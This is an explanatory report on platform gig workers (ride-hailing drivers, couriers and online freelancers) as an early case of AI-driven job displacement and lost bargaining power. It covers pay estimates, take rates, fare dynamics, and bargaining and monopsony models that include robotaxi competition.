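# Platform gig workers as an early test of AI-driven displacement and bargaining power

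## Who platform gig workers are and why they are seen as an early test

Platform gig workers earn money one job at a time through an app or website. The company that runs it, known as the platform, matches them with customers and sets or influences both the customer's price and the worker's pay. Tax authorities and courts usually class these workers as self-employed. The best-known groups are ride-hailing drivers, who carry passengers for companies such as Uber and Lyft, mostly in their own cars; delivery couriers, who bring meals and groceries by car, scooter or bicycle; and online freelancers, who write, translate, design or program for distant clients through marketplaces such as Upwork.

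People who study AI and work watch these jobs for two reasons. Software has assigned, priced and rated the work for more than a decade, longer than in most occupations. AI systems also now do some of the same jobs for paying customers. Language models write copy and translate, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides in driverless taxis. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo was providing roughly 400,000 rides a week. They reason that if AI is going to displace workers or weaken their bargaining power, the effects should appear in these jobs first.

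### How many there are, and how many live on it

Nobody has an accurate worldwide count of platform gig workers. Most platforms do not publish how many people are active on them, and ordinary labour force surveys measure this work poorly, according to *What You Need to Know About the Gig Economy and Platform Workers*, a guide from WIEGO, a research network on informal employment. The World Bank estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million such workers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) reports that 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion in three months. That is about $2,450 each, or a little under $190 a week, before the workers' own costs. This average combines full-time drivers with people who tried the app for a weekend, and rich countries with poor ones.

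The best American data on platform gig workers come from tax forms. In *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) used the income reports that more than 90 platforms send to the tax authority. They counted 1.9 million platform gig workers in 2019 and between 5.6 and 5.8 million in 2023 (the paper gives both figures). Delivery drove most of the growth, which began in the pandemic and did not reverse afterwards. Women's share of the transport and delivery workforce rose from 36% to 44%.

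The tripling may overstate the growth. From 2017 some large platforms stopped reporting drivers who took in less than $20,000 a year, so the 2019 count misses many part-timers. If those people later switched to delivery, where platforms report anyone above $600, they would look like new entrants. The tax forms also cannot separate drivers from couriers, because companies like Uber do both. Figures for drivers alone come from an earlier period. *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (NBER, 2024), by Katharine Abraham, John Haltiwanger and colleagues, counts just over 200,000 self-employed people in the US taxi and limousine industry in 2013 and more than 1.3 million in 2019. City records cited by Garin and colleagues suggest the group has shrunk since then, at least in Chicago, where the number of ride-hailing drivers in 2024 was still about 20% below 2019.

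Most platform gig workers do not rely on platform work for their main income. Garin and colleagues found that before the pandemic, around 85% used it to top up wages from a regular job, and that nearly all the growth since has come from people grossing under $20,000 a year. Atkins, Brummet and Johnson (2025), in *Understanding the Online Platform Based "Gig" Workforce in the U.S*, found a larger share with platform work as their main job. In their 2022 national survey, it was the primary job of 1.6% of adults, and another 2.8% had done some in the previous six months, so it was the main job for more than a third of the platform workers counted. Part of the gap is probably timing. A woman who drives for three months between two office jobs would report driving as her main job if surveyed during those months, but it would appear as a sideline in her tax return for the year. Atkins and colleagues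 also count people who sell goods through platforms, whom Garin and colleagues leave out. Definitions matter even more across the wider literature, where survey estimates of the "gig" workforce range from 1% to 36% of workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* proposes new questions for the July 2026 survey to capture short or intermittent work.

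A small share of drivers can do a large share of the driving, because one full-time driver works as many hours as several occasional ones. Headcounts therefore understate how much of the work is done by people who depend on it for income.

Online freelancers are the hardest to count. Expanded Ramblings' *Upwork Statistics (2026)* (2026) reports that Upwork had 785,000 active clients and $4.0 billion of work in 2025, but these headline figures don't include the number of freelancers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, surveyed online platform workers in Latin America and the Caribbean. eTrade for all reports that the work was not the main source of income for 52% of them. Median pay was $2.57 an hour, and over 53% worked for clients in another country.

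### One ride, from request to payout

A passenger enters a destination, and Uber's software quotes a price and then offers the trip to a nearby driver. The driver sees what the trip will pay and has a few seconds to accept or decline. The driver picks up the passenger, completes the trip and gets a rating, while Uber charges the passenger's card and credits the driver's account. The driver never sets the price. According to a document from the Office of Senator Mike Lee, drivers have alleged that Uber and Lyft prevent them from doing so.

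The driver's pay is also no longer a fixed share of the fare. In *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, an older notice to drivers, Uber used the example of a 20-minute, 10-mile trip in San Francisco. The fare was $19.10, made up of $2.20 to start, $7.80 for the time and $9.10 for the distance. Uber took 25%, or $4.78, and the driver got $14.33. Under the new system, the driver would earn published rates per minute and per mile, which still came to $14.33 on this trip, and Uber's fee would be whatever the passenger paid minus that amount. The driver's pay for this trip stayed the same, but it was no longer tied to the fare.

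Uber next replaced published rates with "upfront fares", which drivers in most US markets have received since August 2022. Uber offers drivers an amount for each trip before they accept it. Uber's *Rider price and driver fare* describes driver earnings as "distinct from the price provided to riders". Algorithmic pay is pay that software sets for each job, in place of a published rate.

A platform's take rate is the share of the customer's payment that it keeps. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) includes receipts from an upfront-fare trip in Columbus, Ohio, for which the driver earned $14.55 and Uber received $13.49, or 48% of the two amounts combined. Uber replied that the driver's trips were not necessarily representative. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, calculated that Uber and Lyft keep between 43% and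 49.5% of each fare. Uber responded that its US take rate is around 20%.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as money Uber keeps. Uber subtracts the commercial insurance it buys for each trip, and its definition of its service fee also leaves out tips, tolls and certain taxes and fees. A take rate is therefore close to useless unless it comes with an explanation of how insurance and taxes were treated. Uber also objects to the test because volunteer riders and drivers sat in the same room, so the drivers had almost no distance to cover before pickup, which is part of what Uber pays for. *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026), from Gridwise, a company that sells data on gig driving, put insurance at 18.3% of the customer's price in Chicago's 20 lowest-income zip codes and 12.5% elsewhere in the area. Adding either number to Uber's 20% gives a total in the thirties. One city's insurance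 costs are a rough guide to the rest of the country, but something else has to explain the remainder, whether taxes, the odd design of the test or a larger cut than Uber admits to.

The driver pays for fuel, repairs, the car's loss of value and income tax out of the payout, and is not paid separately for time spent waiting for a request. Engaged time runs from accepting a job to finishing it, and utilisation is the share of logged-in time that is engaged. Suppose the San Francisco driver waited 15 minutes for the request and spent 5 more reaching the passenger. Engaged time is then 25 minutes out of 40, a utilisation of about 63%, and the $14.33 works out at $34 per engaged hour or $21 per logged-in hour.

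A courier's payout is structured similarly. Uber's *Here's how your fare is calculated* lists a base fare for pickup, drop-off, time and distance, a "trip supplement" that Uber adds when a job looks longer than expected, then promotions and tips. On Upwork, by contrast, freelancers and clients can agree on a price themselves. Upwork's marketplace take rate is 18.7%, and there are no car insurance costs to account for.

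Software assigned the ride, priced it and collected the rating without a human supervisor, and it may also decide who gets a bonus. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to manage workers with little human involvement, from assigning jobs to dismissing people. ILO researchers, drawing on surveys and interviews with 12,000 workers in 100 countries, described platforms as managing "the entire work process with algorithms". Platforms dismiss workers by deactivating them, which means closing their accounts so that they receive no more offers.

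### What self-employed status removes

Garin and colleagues write that platform workers in the United States are independent contractors, so laws on minimum wages, overtime and sick leave do not cover them, and they do not pay into state unemployment insurance. A driver who stops getting trips therefore cannot normally claim unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, Congress temporarily extended benefits to these workers through a special programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

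Independent contractors also lose legal protection for collective bargaining, because the federal law that protects unions covers only employees. If contractors agree among themselves on a minimum price, they risk an antitrust case, much as rival plumbing firms would. Some jurisdictions have since changed some of these rules.

Unions and groups such as Human Rights Watch argue that companies choose the classification to avoid paying the minimum wage and benefits. But many workers like the flexible hours that come with it. Atkins and colleagues review several studies in which drivers name this flexibility as a main attraction; most Uber drivers in one London survey said they would want a substantial raise before taking a job with more fixed hours.

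The new international standard still treats employees differently from other platform workers. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to platform workers whatever their status and requires governments to make platforms explain and review deactivations. But its binding rules on minimum pay and expenses cover only workers in an employment relationship. For everyone else, governments need only "give consideration" to such measures. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* notes that the United States voted against the convention, which binds only countries that ratify it.

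### The claim in four premises

The case for treating gig workers as an early test of what AI will do to workers generally rests on four premises.

1. AI now performs the group's whole task commercially. A navigation app that makes a driver faster would not qualify. A car that collects the passenger, makes the trip and takes the fare does, and so does a language model that hands a client a finished translation.
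2. Software already manages the group, so any effect of algorithmic management on pay or leverage has had years to appear.
3. Few institutions cushion the group, so effects show early. No notice period, severance pay or union contract stands between a fall in demand and a driver's income.
4. What happens to this group will happen to others.

The first three premises would make gig workers an early case, but the fourth is needed to make them a test of what will happen to other workers. The fourth is also hard to reconcile with the premise about cushions. If drivers feel the effects early because nothing protects them, nurses or accountants, who have contracts and professional bodies, may feel them later, more weakly or in another form.

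In *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, the digital labour sociologist Antonio Casilli puts gig work, data labelling and social media posting on one continuum because companies use all three to train AI, which is one reason to expect other workers to follow gig workers. He notes that drivers and couriers have long generated the data behind autonomous vehicles and delivery drones. The payment company Klarna is a more concrete example. To Vima reports that Klarna announced in 2024 that it would replace hundreds of customer service positions with a chatbot, then brought humans back as gig workers after customers complained, on what its chief executive called an "Uber-style model". However, Garin (2024) cautions that the rise of app-based work in the United States is real only for drivers and has not reached the broader labour market.

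### Losing the work and losing leverage

People often run two questions together here: whether machines are replacing these workers, and whether the workers are losing leverage.

Displacement is the loss of work, in jobs or hours, because a machine does the task. It concerns a particular task and the people who did it, so it can happen while total employment grows. Waymo's head of public policy, Justin Kintz, told Fortune (2026) that the company's investments bring "new, non-college and trades-work roles" to American communities. Even if he is right, drivers could still lose trips.

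Leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to get better terms by refusing, leaving or withholding work, alone or together. Workers can lose it without any automation, for instance when a recession leaves them with no other jobs to go to. They can also keep it while machines take their work, as American dockworkers on the Pacific coast did in 1960, when their union accepted labour-saving methods in return for job guarantees and early-retirement money.

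| | Workers keep leverage | Workers lose leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines take the work** | Pacific coast dockworkers, 1960: fewer hands per ship, on terms their union negotiated | Klarna's customer service: a chatbot handles routine enquiries, and humans return as gig workers (To Vima) |
| **Machines do not take the work** | Uber in Brazil, 2026: drivers were scarce in a tight labour market, and the company moved spending from attracting customers to attracting drivers (Uber) | A hypothetical platform drops its published rates, and drivers with no better alternative accept lower offers for the same number of trips |

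The Klarna entry is the least certain, because a move to gig terms suggests that workers have less leverage but doesn't measure it. The Brazilian entry may not last, because Uber said in August that it saw early signs of driver supply improving, and if drivers stop being scarce, the company has less reason to spend money on them.

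## What drivers and couriers earn, and why hourly pay can hide lost work

People are likely to look first at hourly pay to see whether robotaxis or software have hurt drivers. Published figures for American drivers and couriers range from under $1 an hour to more than $35. Pay does differ between cities and between driving and delivery, but most of the spread comes from how researchers count hours and what they subtract from earnings.

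### What an hourly figure leaves in and out

Gross earnings are what the worker receives before paying for the vehicle, and net earnings are what remains afterwards. Researchers can divide either sum by logged-in hours or by engaged hours, and they can include tips or leave them out. Net pay per logged-in hour, before tips and income tax, is:

*net hourly pay = fare per engaged hour × (1 − take rate) × utilisation − costs per hour*

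The take rate here is the share of the passenger's payment that does not reach the driver, including insurance and taxes. Suppose passengers pay $40 per engaged hour, the take rate is 25%, utilisation is 0.6 and the car costs $6 per logged-in hour. The driver gets $30 per engaged hour, which is $18 per logged-in hour, and keeps $12 of that after paying for the car.

A platform could truthfully advertise the same work at $30 an hour by dividing by engaged time and ignoring car costs. Including waiting time would lower the figure to $18, and then subtracting only fuel and maintenance, at perhaps $3 an hour, would lower it to $15. Research commonly leaves out waiting time too. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of Lyft drivers, measures working time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. California's pay floor for gig workers also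 excludes waiting time.

### The main estimates

Uber commissioned the best-known early estimate. Jonathan Hall, Uber's research director, and the Princeton economist Alan Krueger used company records from October 2015 to estimate that drivers earned an average of $19.35 an hour after Uber's fees but before vehicle costs. They put those costs at $2.94 to $6.46 an hour, which leaves roughly $13 to $16. The lower cost figure assumes a part-time driver who would have owned the car anyway. Hall and Krueger counted all the time a driver had the app on, although Jacobs, Reich and colleagues (2024) write in *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* that Uber's researchers leave waiting time out of the hours they count.

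Lawrence Mishel used Uber's own data to reach a much lower number in *Uber and the labor market* (2018), published by the Economic Policy Institute, a labour-aligned think tank. Starting from drivers' fares nationwide, he found that Uber's fees took about a third of what passengers paid. After those fees and vehicle costs, drivers made $11.77 an hour, or $10.87 after the extra payroll tax that self-employed people owe. Mishel then subtracted the cost of a modest benefits package to get $9.21, which he considered comparable to an employee's wage. This was below the local minimum wage in 13 of Uber's 20 major markets.

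Whether to subtract benefits depends on the driver. Someone who already has health insurance through an office job doesn't need to buy it, so $10.87 is closer to what that person gains from driving. For someone who lives on driving, $9.21 is the fairer comparison. Estimates from those years could also change substantially with the method. A team at MIT announced a median profit of $3.37 an hour in 2018, and one of its members revised it to between $8.55 and $10 after Hall criticized the calculation.

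Jacobs and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, were the first to measure drivers and couriers together in detail. The Ford Foundation funded them, and Gridwise supplied records from its tracking app for two weeks in January 2022. The records covered 52,370 trips by 1,088 people in Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle. For vehicle costs they used 58.5 cents a mile, the rate the US tax authority allows for business driving, which is meant to cover the full cost of owning and running a car. These are their medians:

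| | Per engaged hour, before costs, with tips | Per logged-in hour, before costs, with tips | Per logged-in hour, after costs, with tips | Per logged-in hour, after costs, without tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drivers, California** | $35.62 | $24.07 | $9.09 | $7.12 |
| **Drivers, other cities** | $37.98 | $26.92 | $12.94 | $10.64 |
| **Couriers, California** | $31.35 | $21.10 | $13.62 | $5.93 |
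| **Couriers, other cities** | $28.23 | $18.94 | $9.87 | $0.48 |

A California driver's $35.62 and $9.09 an hour are both figures for the same work. Drivers and couriers spent about 30% of their shifts waiting or returning from a drop-off. Drivers in California also covered a median of 24 miles per logged-in hour, which cost them about $14. Couriers drove about half as far but depended far more on tips. Without tips, the typical courier outside California would have earned 48 cents an hour after expenses.

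The cost per mile is the most contested of these choices. Platforms argue that only running costs should count, because drivers would own a car anyway, and they favour a rate of about 30 cents a mile. That rate would raise the California courier's $13.62 to $17.12. Jacobs and colleagues reply that people working at least 20 hours a week make most of the trips, and that passenger drivers typically replace their cars every three to five years. Running costs are enough for someone deciding whether to log in for one evening, but a person who makes a living from the app also has to count the cost of the next car. Even at 30 cents a mile, Jacobs and colleagues found that most drivers and couriers earned less than the equivalent of their local minimum wage.

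Sources disagree less about gross pay. Uber reported median gross earnings of $33 an hour for Californian drivers and couriers in late 2023, counting only time with a passenger or order on board. Jacobs and colleagues converted this to $29.20 per engaged hour, slightly below their own estimate of $32.02. However, the Gridwise users in their sample are more likely than other workers to use several apps and may earn more than average. Their net figures also come from only 434 people because DoorDash's records lacked shift times.

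Two studies of Seattle drivers in 2020 reached very different estimates of net hourly pay, largely because they treated waiting time and vehicle costs differently. One, led by Louis Hyman at Cornell with data from Uber and Lyft, put it at $23.25. The other, by James Parrott and Michael Reich, put it at $11.43. Hyman counted waiting time only when it ended in a ride. Under the usual definition, his gross figure fell to $23.20 an hour, almost identical to Parrott and Reich's $23.32. Nearly all the remaining gap in net pay came from vehicle costs, which Hyman set at 19 cents a mile and Parrott and Reich at 55.

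Another low estimate comes from Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), which includes a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. They reported receiving $16.90 an hour, counting tips and waiting time. Subtracting vehicle costs at the tax authority's rate left $7.53, and subtracting the value of benefits that employers normally provide left $5.12, about 29% below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Human Rights Watch calls the $5.12 a median in one place and an average in another. A drivers' association recruited the respondents, partly through social media, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Human Rights Watch warns against generalising from the sample. It asked the platforms for median hourly pay and work expenses in Texas, but none supplied them.

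*The Gig Trap* includes the records of an Instacart shopper in Houston who had logged more than 1,500 orders over 126 weeks. She earned $25.84 per active hour, but $14.89 per hour once waiting was included. After her estimated expenses and self-employment taxes, she kept about $8.39 per hour. Her weekly pay also swung between $300 and $1,100 for the same number of hours, which an hourly average hides.

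The newest figures come from Solo, a company that tracks gig workers' income. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, an industry newsletter, gives Solo's average for drivers and couriers as $17.06 an hour in 2025, down 2% from $17.41. It does not state how Solo treats waiting time or vehicle costs. Solo (2026) has since reported a steeper fall of 3.3% for 2025, averaged over 17 metropolitan areas, then a recovery to $17.94 in early 2026. Pay rose in 16 of the 17 areas, by 7.0% for ride-hailing and a similar amount for food delivery. The average is now 2.6% above its 2024 level, which is probably less than consumer prices rose over the same period.

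Longer records also show weak pay growth. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) used Chicago trip data and found that earnings per driving hour peaked in August 2021, then lagged inflation through 2023. In Britain, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) found that after Uber changed its pay algorithm, hourly pay stagnated and the company kept a growing share of fares.

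### Why a fare increase does not last

If Uber raises fares by 10% and keeps its take rate the same, drivers earn more per hour at first, but their hourly earnings then fall back to about what they were before. Anyone with an approved account can log in, so better pay leads existing drivers to work more hours and brings in new ones. Higher fares also put off some passengers. More drivers then compete for fewer trips and spend more of their time waiting.

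Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, measured this in 36 US cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed its base fares in every city, often at different times, and made large cuts in January 2015 and January 2016. The researchers compared each city with itself before and after a change, adjusting for weekly nationwide movements and the city's own trend. They counted all time online as work and defined utilisation as the share of that time with a passenger in the car, which is narrower than engaged time.

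In the first week after a 10% fare increase, gross hourly earnings rose by about 6%. By the eighth week the gain was around 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, a 10% increase raised hourly earnings by an average of 0.7%, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Utilisation fell by about 7% and surge pricing, the extra charge at busy times, by about 2%. Together, these falls offset almost all of the fare increase (1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 ≈ 1). Passengers took about 2.5% fewer hours of rides but waited about 6% less time for a car, because more drivers were idle nearby. Fare cuts had the opposite effects.

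The researchers summarise the mechanism in one equation, which leaves out the platform's commission:

*D(p + φ(x)) = x × H((p − c)x)*

*p* is the price of an hour of rides, *x* is utilisation, and *φ(x)* is the cost to passengers of waiting for a car, which rises as drivers get busier. The left side is the number of ride hours passengers want. On the right, *c* is the driver's extra cost of carrying a passenger rather than waiting for one, so *(p − c)x* is what a driver makes from an hour online. *H* is the number of hours drivers choose to work at that rate, and multiplying it by *x* gives the ride hours they supply. If *H* responds strongly to pay, a higher *p* mainly lowers *x*.

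Economists call supply elastic when a small change in pay produces a large change in hours. In an earlier version of the study, *Labor Market Equilibration*, Hall and colleagues attributed the elasticity to drivers' freedom to choose their hours and the low barriers to joining. They cite a similar pattern among American estate agents on fixed percentage commissions. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti found that these agents did not earn more when house prices were higher, because more people became agents and each sold fewer homes.

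Two of the three researchers worked for Uber and held its shares, and the third is married to a former Uber employee and shareholder. Their contract gave Uber no right to review the manuscript, but the result suits the company because it implies that fare cuts barely hurt drivers' hourly pay. A more substantive limit is that every city had fare changes, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers found no sign that earnings or utilisation were drifting before a change, and the results held in shorter periods and after adjusting for local unemployment. The data end before Uber separated drivers' pay from passengers' fares, although the researchers expect the same process wherever platforms pay by the trip.

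Hourly pay probably did not fall all the way back to its old level. Drivers worked more hours in total after a fare increase, which suggests that driving had become more attractive. Part of the attraction may be lower costs, because drivers slow down or park when the car is empty.

### What happens to pay when demand falls

The same process should happen when passengers take fewer trips with human drivers, whether because of a recession or the arrival of a robotaxi company. Hall and colleagues studied fare changes and did not test this case, but drivers' choices about when to log in should matter in the same way.

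Suppose a city has 1,000 drivers who each log in for 30 hours a week, with the same fares, take rate, utilisation and costs as in the earlier example. Demand then falls by 10% while fares stay the same. The table shows three possible responses.

| Weekly figures | Before | Drivers keep all their hours | Logged-in hours fall by 7% | Hours fall until pay recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engaged hours** | 18,000 | 16,200 | 16,200 | 16,200 |
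| **Logged-in hours** | 30,000 | 30,000 | 27,900 | 27,000 |
| **Utilisation** | 60% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| **Net hourly pay** | $12.00 | $10.20 | $11.42 | $12.00 |
| **All drivers' net pay** | $360,000 | $306,000 | $318,600 | $324,000 |

With completely inelastic supply, drivers have no alternative and keep logging in. A 10% fall in demand then cuts net hourly pay by 15%, because fare income falls while car costs stay the same. With fully elastic supply, hourly pay returns to its original level, but a tenth of the work is gone and drivers as a group earn $36,000 a week less from the app, a loss that hourly pay alone would not show.

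Average hourly pay covers only people who are still driving, so stable pay is no evidence that nobody was displaced. The average can even rise if those who leave were earning less per hour than those who stay.

Headcounts can also hide lost work. The 3,000 missing hours could mean that 100 drivers leave or that all 1,000 lose three hours a week. Hall and colleagues found that hours per driver responded more to fare changes than the number of active drivers did, which suggests that much of the adjustment would be shorter hours for drivers who remain on the platform. Driver numbers can also fall without dismissals. Mishel calculated that Uber drivers worked an average of three months a year, so the workforce shrinks whenever new drivers stop replacing those who leave.

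Displacement of this kind may do little harm when demand falls only slightly. If supply is elastic, the people who leave must have had something else to do that was worth about $12 an hour to them, or they would have accepted less and stayed. Their departure also protects drivers with worse alternatives, who keep their trips and their pay. This argument weakens as the fall in demand gets larger, because occasional drivers supply only part of the work. In Jacobs and colleagues' sample, passenger drivers working under 20 hours a week made about 22% of the trips, while those working 32 hours or more made 49%. The sample leaves out the most occasional drivers, so the first share is somewhat too low. Even so, a fall in demand of a third or a half would have to affect people who drive for a living.

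The objection also holds only if drivers' other options stay as good as they were. With free entry, hourly pay settles near what drivers could earn from another job or app. Hourly pay could therefore fall because warehouses had stopped hiring, even if demand for rides was unchanged, or it could hold steady while rides disappeared. Solo's 2025 decline and 2026 recovery fit several such explanations, and hourly averages cannot show which is correct.

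Measuring displacement requires human drivers' total trips or engaged hours, their logged-in hours, and the weekly income of those who were already working when demand changed. Comparing pay between cities with and without robotaxis requires the same figures. Platforms have this data but rarely publish it. Chicago releases trip records, but to study individual drivers' earnings, *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* had to use an algorithm to estimate which trips belonged to the same driver.

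## What bargaining power is and how a possible replacement changes it

The option of using robotaxis can lower drivers' pay even while humans still drive every trip. A platform that could send a driverless car loses less when a driver turns down a trip, so it has less reason to offer drivers good pay.

Economists describe bargaining power in terms of outside options, meaning the best alternative each side has if the two fail to agree. For a driver, it might be a trip on another app, a warehouse shift or an evening at home. For the platform, it is whatever it could still earn from the passenger. Workers have the most leverage when their alternatives are good and the platform's are bad. Alternatives affect pay outside the gig economy too. In *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, Caldwell and Danieli estimated how many suitable jobs German workers had and found that differences in these options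 explained 20% of the gap between men's and women's earnings.

High pay is not a reliable sign of leverage. A courier in a newly launched city may earn $30 an hour thanks to bonuses but have no way to stop the platform from ending them. A scarce skill helps only if several buyers want it. For example, someone who translates patents from Finnish into Korean is in a weak position if one agency sends all the work. Drivers in Brazil had leverage in 2026 even though their skill was common, because Uber was short of drivers. Legal rights don't always affect pay. A driver may have the right to appeal against deactivation but still have to take whatever fares the app offers. Job satisfaction can even reduce leverage, because a driver who loves choosing her own hours will accept a larger pay cut before she leaves.

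### The price of a trip with and without a robotaxi

A standard bargaining formula shows how the two sides' alternatives affect pay:

*pay = worker's outside option + worker's share × (value of the job − worker's outside option − platform's outside option)*

The part in brackets is the gain from making a deal, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could elsewhere. Suppose a trip is worth $20, the driver's outside option is worth $8, and the driver's share of the gain is a quarter. If the platform has no other way to serve the passenger, its outside option is zero and the driver gets 8 + ¼ × (20 − 8 − 0) = $11.

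Now suppose the platform owns a robotaxi that could make the trip for $14. The platform could then earn $6 without the driver, so pay falls to 8 + ¼ × (20 − 8 − 6) = $9.50. The driver still makes the trip because $9.50 is less than $14, so a count of robotaxi rides would not show the loss in pay. If the robotaxi cost is $8, there is nothing left to divide and pay falls to $8. Below that, the platform uses the robotaxi, because the driver would do better elsewhere than by matching its price.

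Once the platform has its own robotaxi, the driver's pay no longer depends on the value of the trip. It equals the driver's outside option plus a share of the gap between that and the robotaxi's cost, or $8 + ¼ × ($14 − $8) = $9.50. The driver would still get $9.50 if passengers became willing to pay $30. The robotaxi's cost is also the most a driver can get, so drivers who captured the entire gain would get $14, compared with $20 without the robotaxi.

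The platform can't send a rival's robotaxi when a driver refuses a trip, so its outside option stays at zero. Instead, competition lowers the driver's pay by lowering the fare. If the rival sells the same ride for $14 and passengers compare prices, the platform can charge no more than $14. The driver again gets $9.50, but the savings go to passengers, and the platform earns less too. The rival might instead rent its cars to the platform, at say $17 a trip, which gives the platform a weaker fallback than owning them.

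| Robotaxi | Value of the trip to the platform | Platform's outside option | Driver's pay | Platform keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $20 | $0 | $11.00 | $9.00 |
| **Platform's own, at a cost of $14** | $20 | $6 | $9.50 | $10.50 |
| **Platform's own, at a cost of $8** | $20 | $12 | $8.00 | $12.00 |
| **Rival's, selling rides at $14** | $14 | $0 | $9.50 | $4.50 |
| **Rival's, rented to the platform at $17** | $20 | $3 | $10.25 | $9.75 |

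Real passengers probably compare prices less than the example assumes. NBER's *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* (2026) reports an average gap of $3.50 between Uber's and Lyft's prices for identical trips, on an average fare of $24.61. Gaps that large would be hard to sustain if most people checked both apps, so a rival's robotaxis may push fares down only slowly. But competition from a robotaxi company is worse for drivers than competition from Lyft was, because the robotaxi company takes trips away without hiring drivers, and so adds nothing to their outside options.

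### How much power platforms have over pay

Drivers don't haggle over each trip, so what restrains the platform is how many hours of driving it would lose by offering less. Economists call this power to set pay monopsony. They measure it by the elasticity of labour supply to the company, meaning the percentage change in the hours people work for it when it changes pay by 1%. A company that maximises its profit would follow this rule:

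*pay = value of an extra hour's work ÷ (1 + 1 / elasticity)*

If every worker would leave at the slightest pay cut, elasticity is infinite and workers get the full value of their work. At an elasticity of 1, they get half of that value.

Caldwell and Oehlsen (2018), in *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap*, measured this with experiments on Uber drivers in Boston in 2016 and Houston in 2017. They offered randomly chosen drivers a week without Uber's fee, which raised hourly earnings by 25% to 39%. Some could not drive for Lyft, because it was absent from Houston during the first experiment there and, in Boston, required cars from 2004 or later, while Uber accepted them back to 2001. For every 10% increase in pay, drivers with access to Lyft increased their Uber hours by 12.8%, compared with 8% for drivers without access. The difference probably came from hours they would otherwise have worked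 for Lyft. The experimental estimates are imprecise, but a larger Uber bonus programme produced a similar gap.

A newer version of the study, *Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2026), reports that access to one competing app nearly doubles the elasticity and cuts the implied markdown from 68% to about 50%. The markdown is the share of the value of their work that drivers would not receive under the formula. Caldwell and Oehlsen disclose that Oehlsen used to work for Uber and that the data came under an agreement with the company, which checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

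Drivers in the experiments normally paid Uber a fee of 20% to 28%, so neither percentage describes what Uber actually took. A one-week offer shows how existing drivers rearrange their week, but not how many people would quit or join over several months, so it probably understates how much driving Uber would lose by cutting pay permanently. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, tried to estimate this longer-term response with a model that allows for drivers who use several apps. Fisher used public data on Uber from around 2017, including the fare changes that Hall and colleagues studied, to estimate an elasticity of 4.27, and concluded that Uber's power lowered drivers' earnings by about 15%. The method assumes that Uber chose its commission to maximise profit, which is debatable for a company that was losing money to grow.

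The lowest estimate comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short online tasks for small payments. Workers there can switch employers in seconds, yet *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) found an elasticity of only about 0.1. The results were similar in a large set of task listings and in five experiments that randomised payments. Perhaps workers don't think a few extra cents are worth the trouble of comparing tasks.

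| Work | Elasticity | Pay the formula gives for work worth $20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical Turk (Dube and colleagues)** | 0.1 | $1.82 |
| **Uber, without access to Lyft, one week (Caldwell and Oehlsen)** | 0.8 | $8.89 |
| **Uber, with access to Lyft, one week (Caldwell and Oehlsen)** | 1.28 | $11.23 |
| **Uber, longer run (Fisher)** | 4.27 | $16.20 |

The dollar figures show how sensitive the formula is to the elasticity. They do not estimate anyone's real pay.

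Online work doesn't always leave workers this weak. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) studied freelancers who bid for jobs at prices they choose. Job seekers far outnumbered jobs, but workers still kept a substantial share of the gain, partly because clients did not look at every bidder and one freelancer was rarely a perfect substitute for another. Outside options mattered here too. A bidder who saw little competition for similar jobs could expect to find other work, and so had less reason to bid low.

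A robotaxi also changes the monopsony calculation. A platform that can serve a trip by robotaxi for $14 will not spend more than that to obtain one more human trip, so $14 replaces $20 in the formula. At an elasticity of 1.28, pay falls from $11.23 to $7.86. Some drivers stop working at the lower rate, and robotaxis take over their trips. Unlike in the bargain over a single trip, lower pay and displacement occur together.

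### Does the freedom to leave give drivers leverage?

One view is that flexible work gives people more leverage than ordinary employment does, even without a union or a contract, because they can leave more easily. Gig workers can stop at any moment without giving notice, and many use several apps. A driver who wants better pay can switch to Lyft immediately, while an employee has to find another job first.

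Caldwell and Oehlsen show that having a second app makes drivers much more willing to switch between platforms when relative pay changes. They cite an estimate that three quarters of drivers work for both Uber and Lyft. Drivers who keep both apps open and take the first request also spend less time waiting. In Houston, where drivers were idle for about 40% of their time online, halving the wait would have raised earnings by a third. Using both apps this way takes effort, though, and younger drivers seemed to be better at it. Platforms can also compete by improving their terms. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* examines a pay guarantee that Lyft introduced in 2024 and argues that such policies could be an alternative to regulation.

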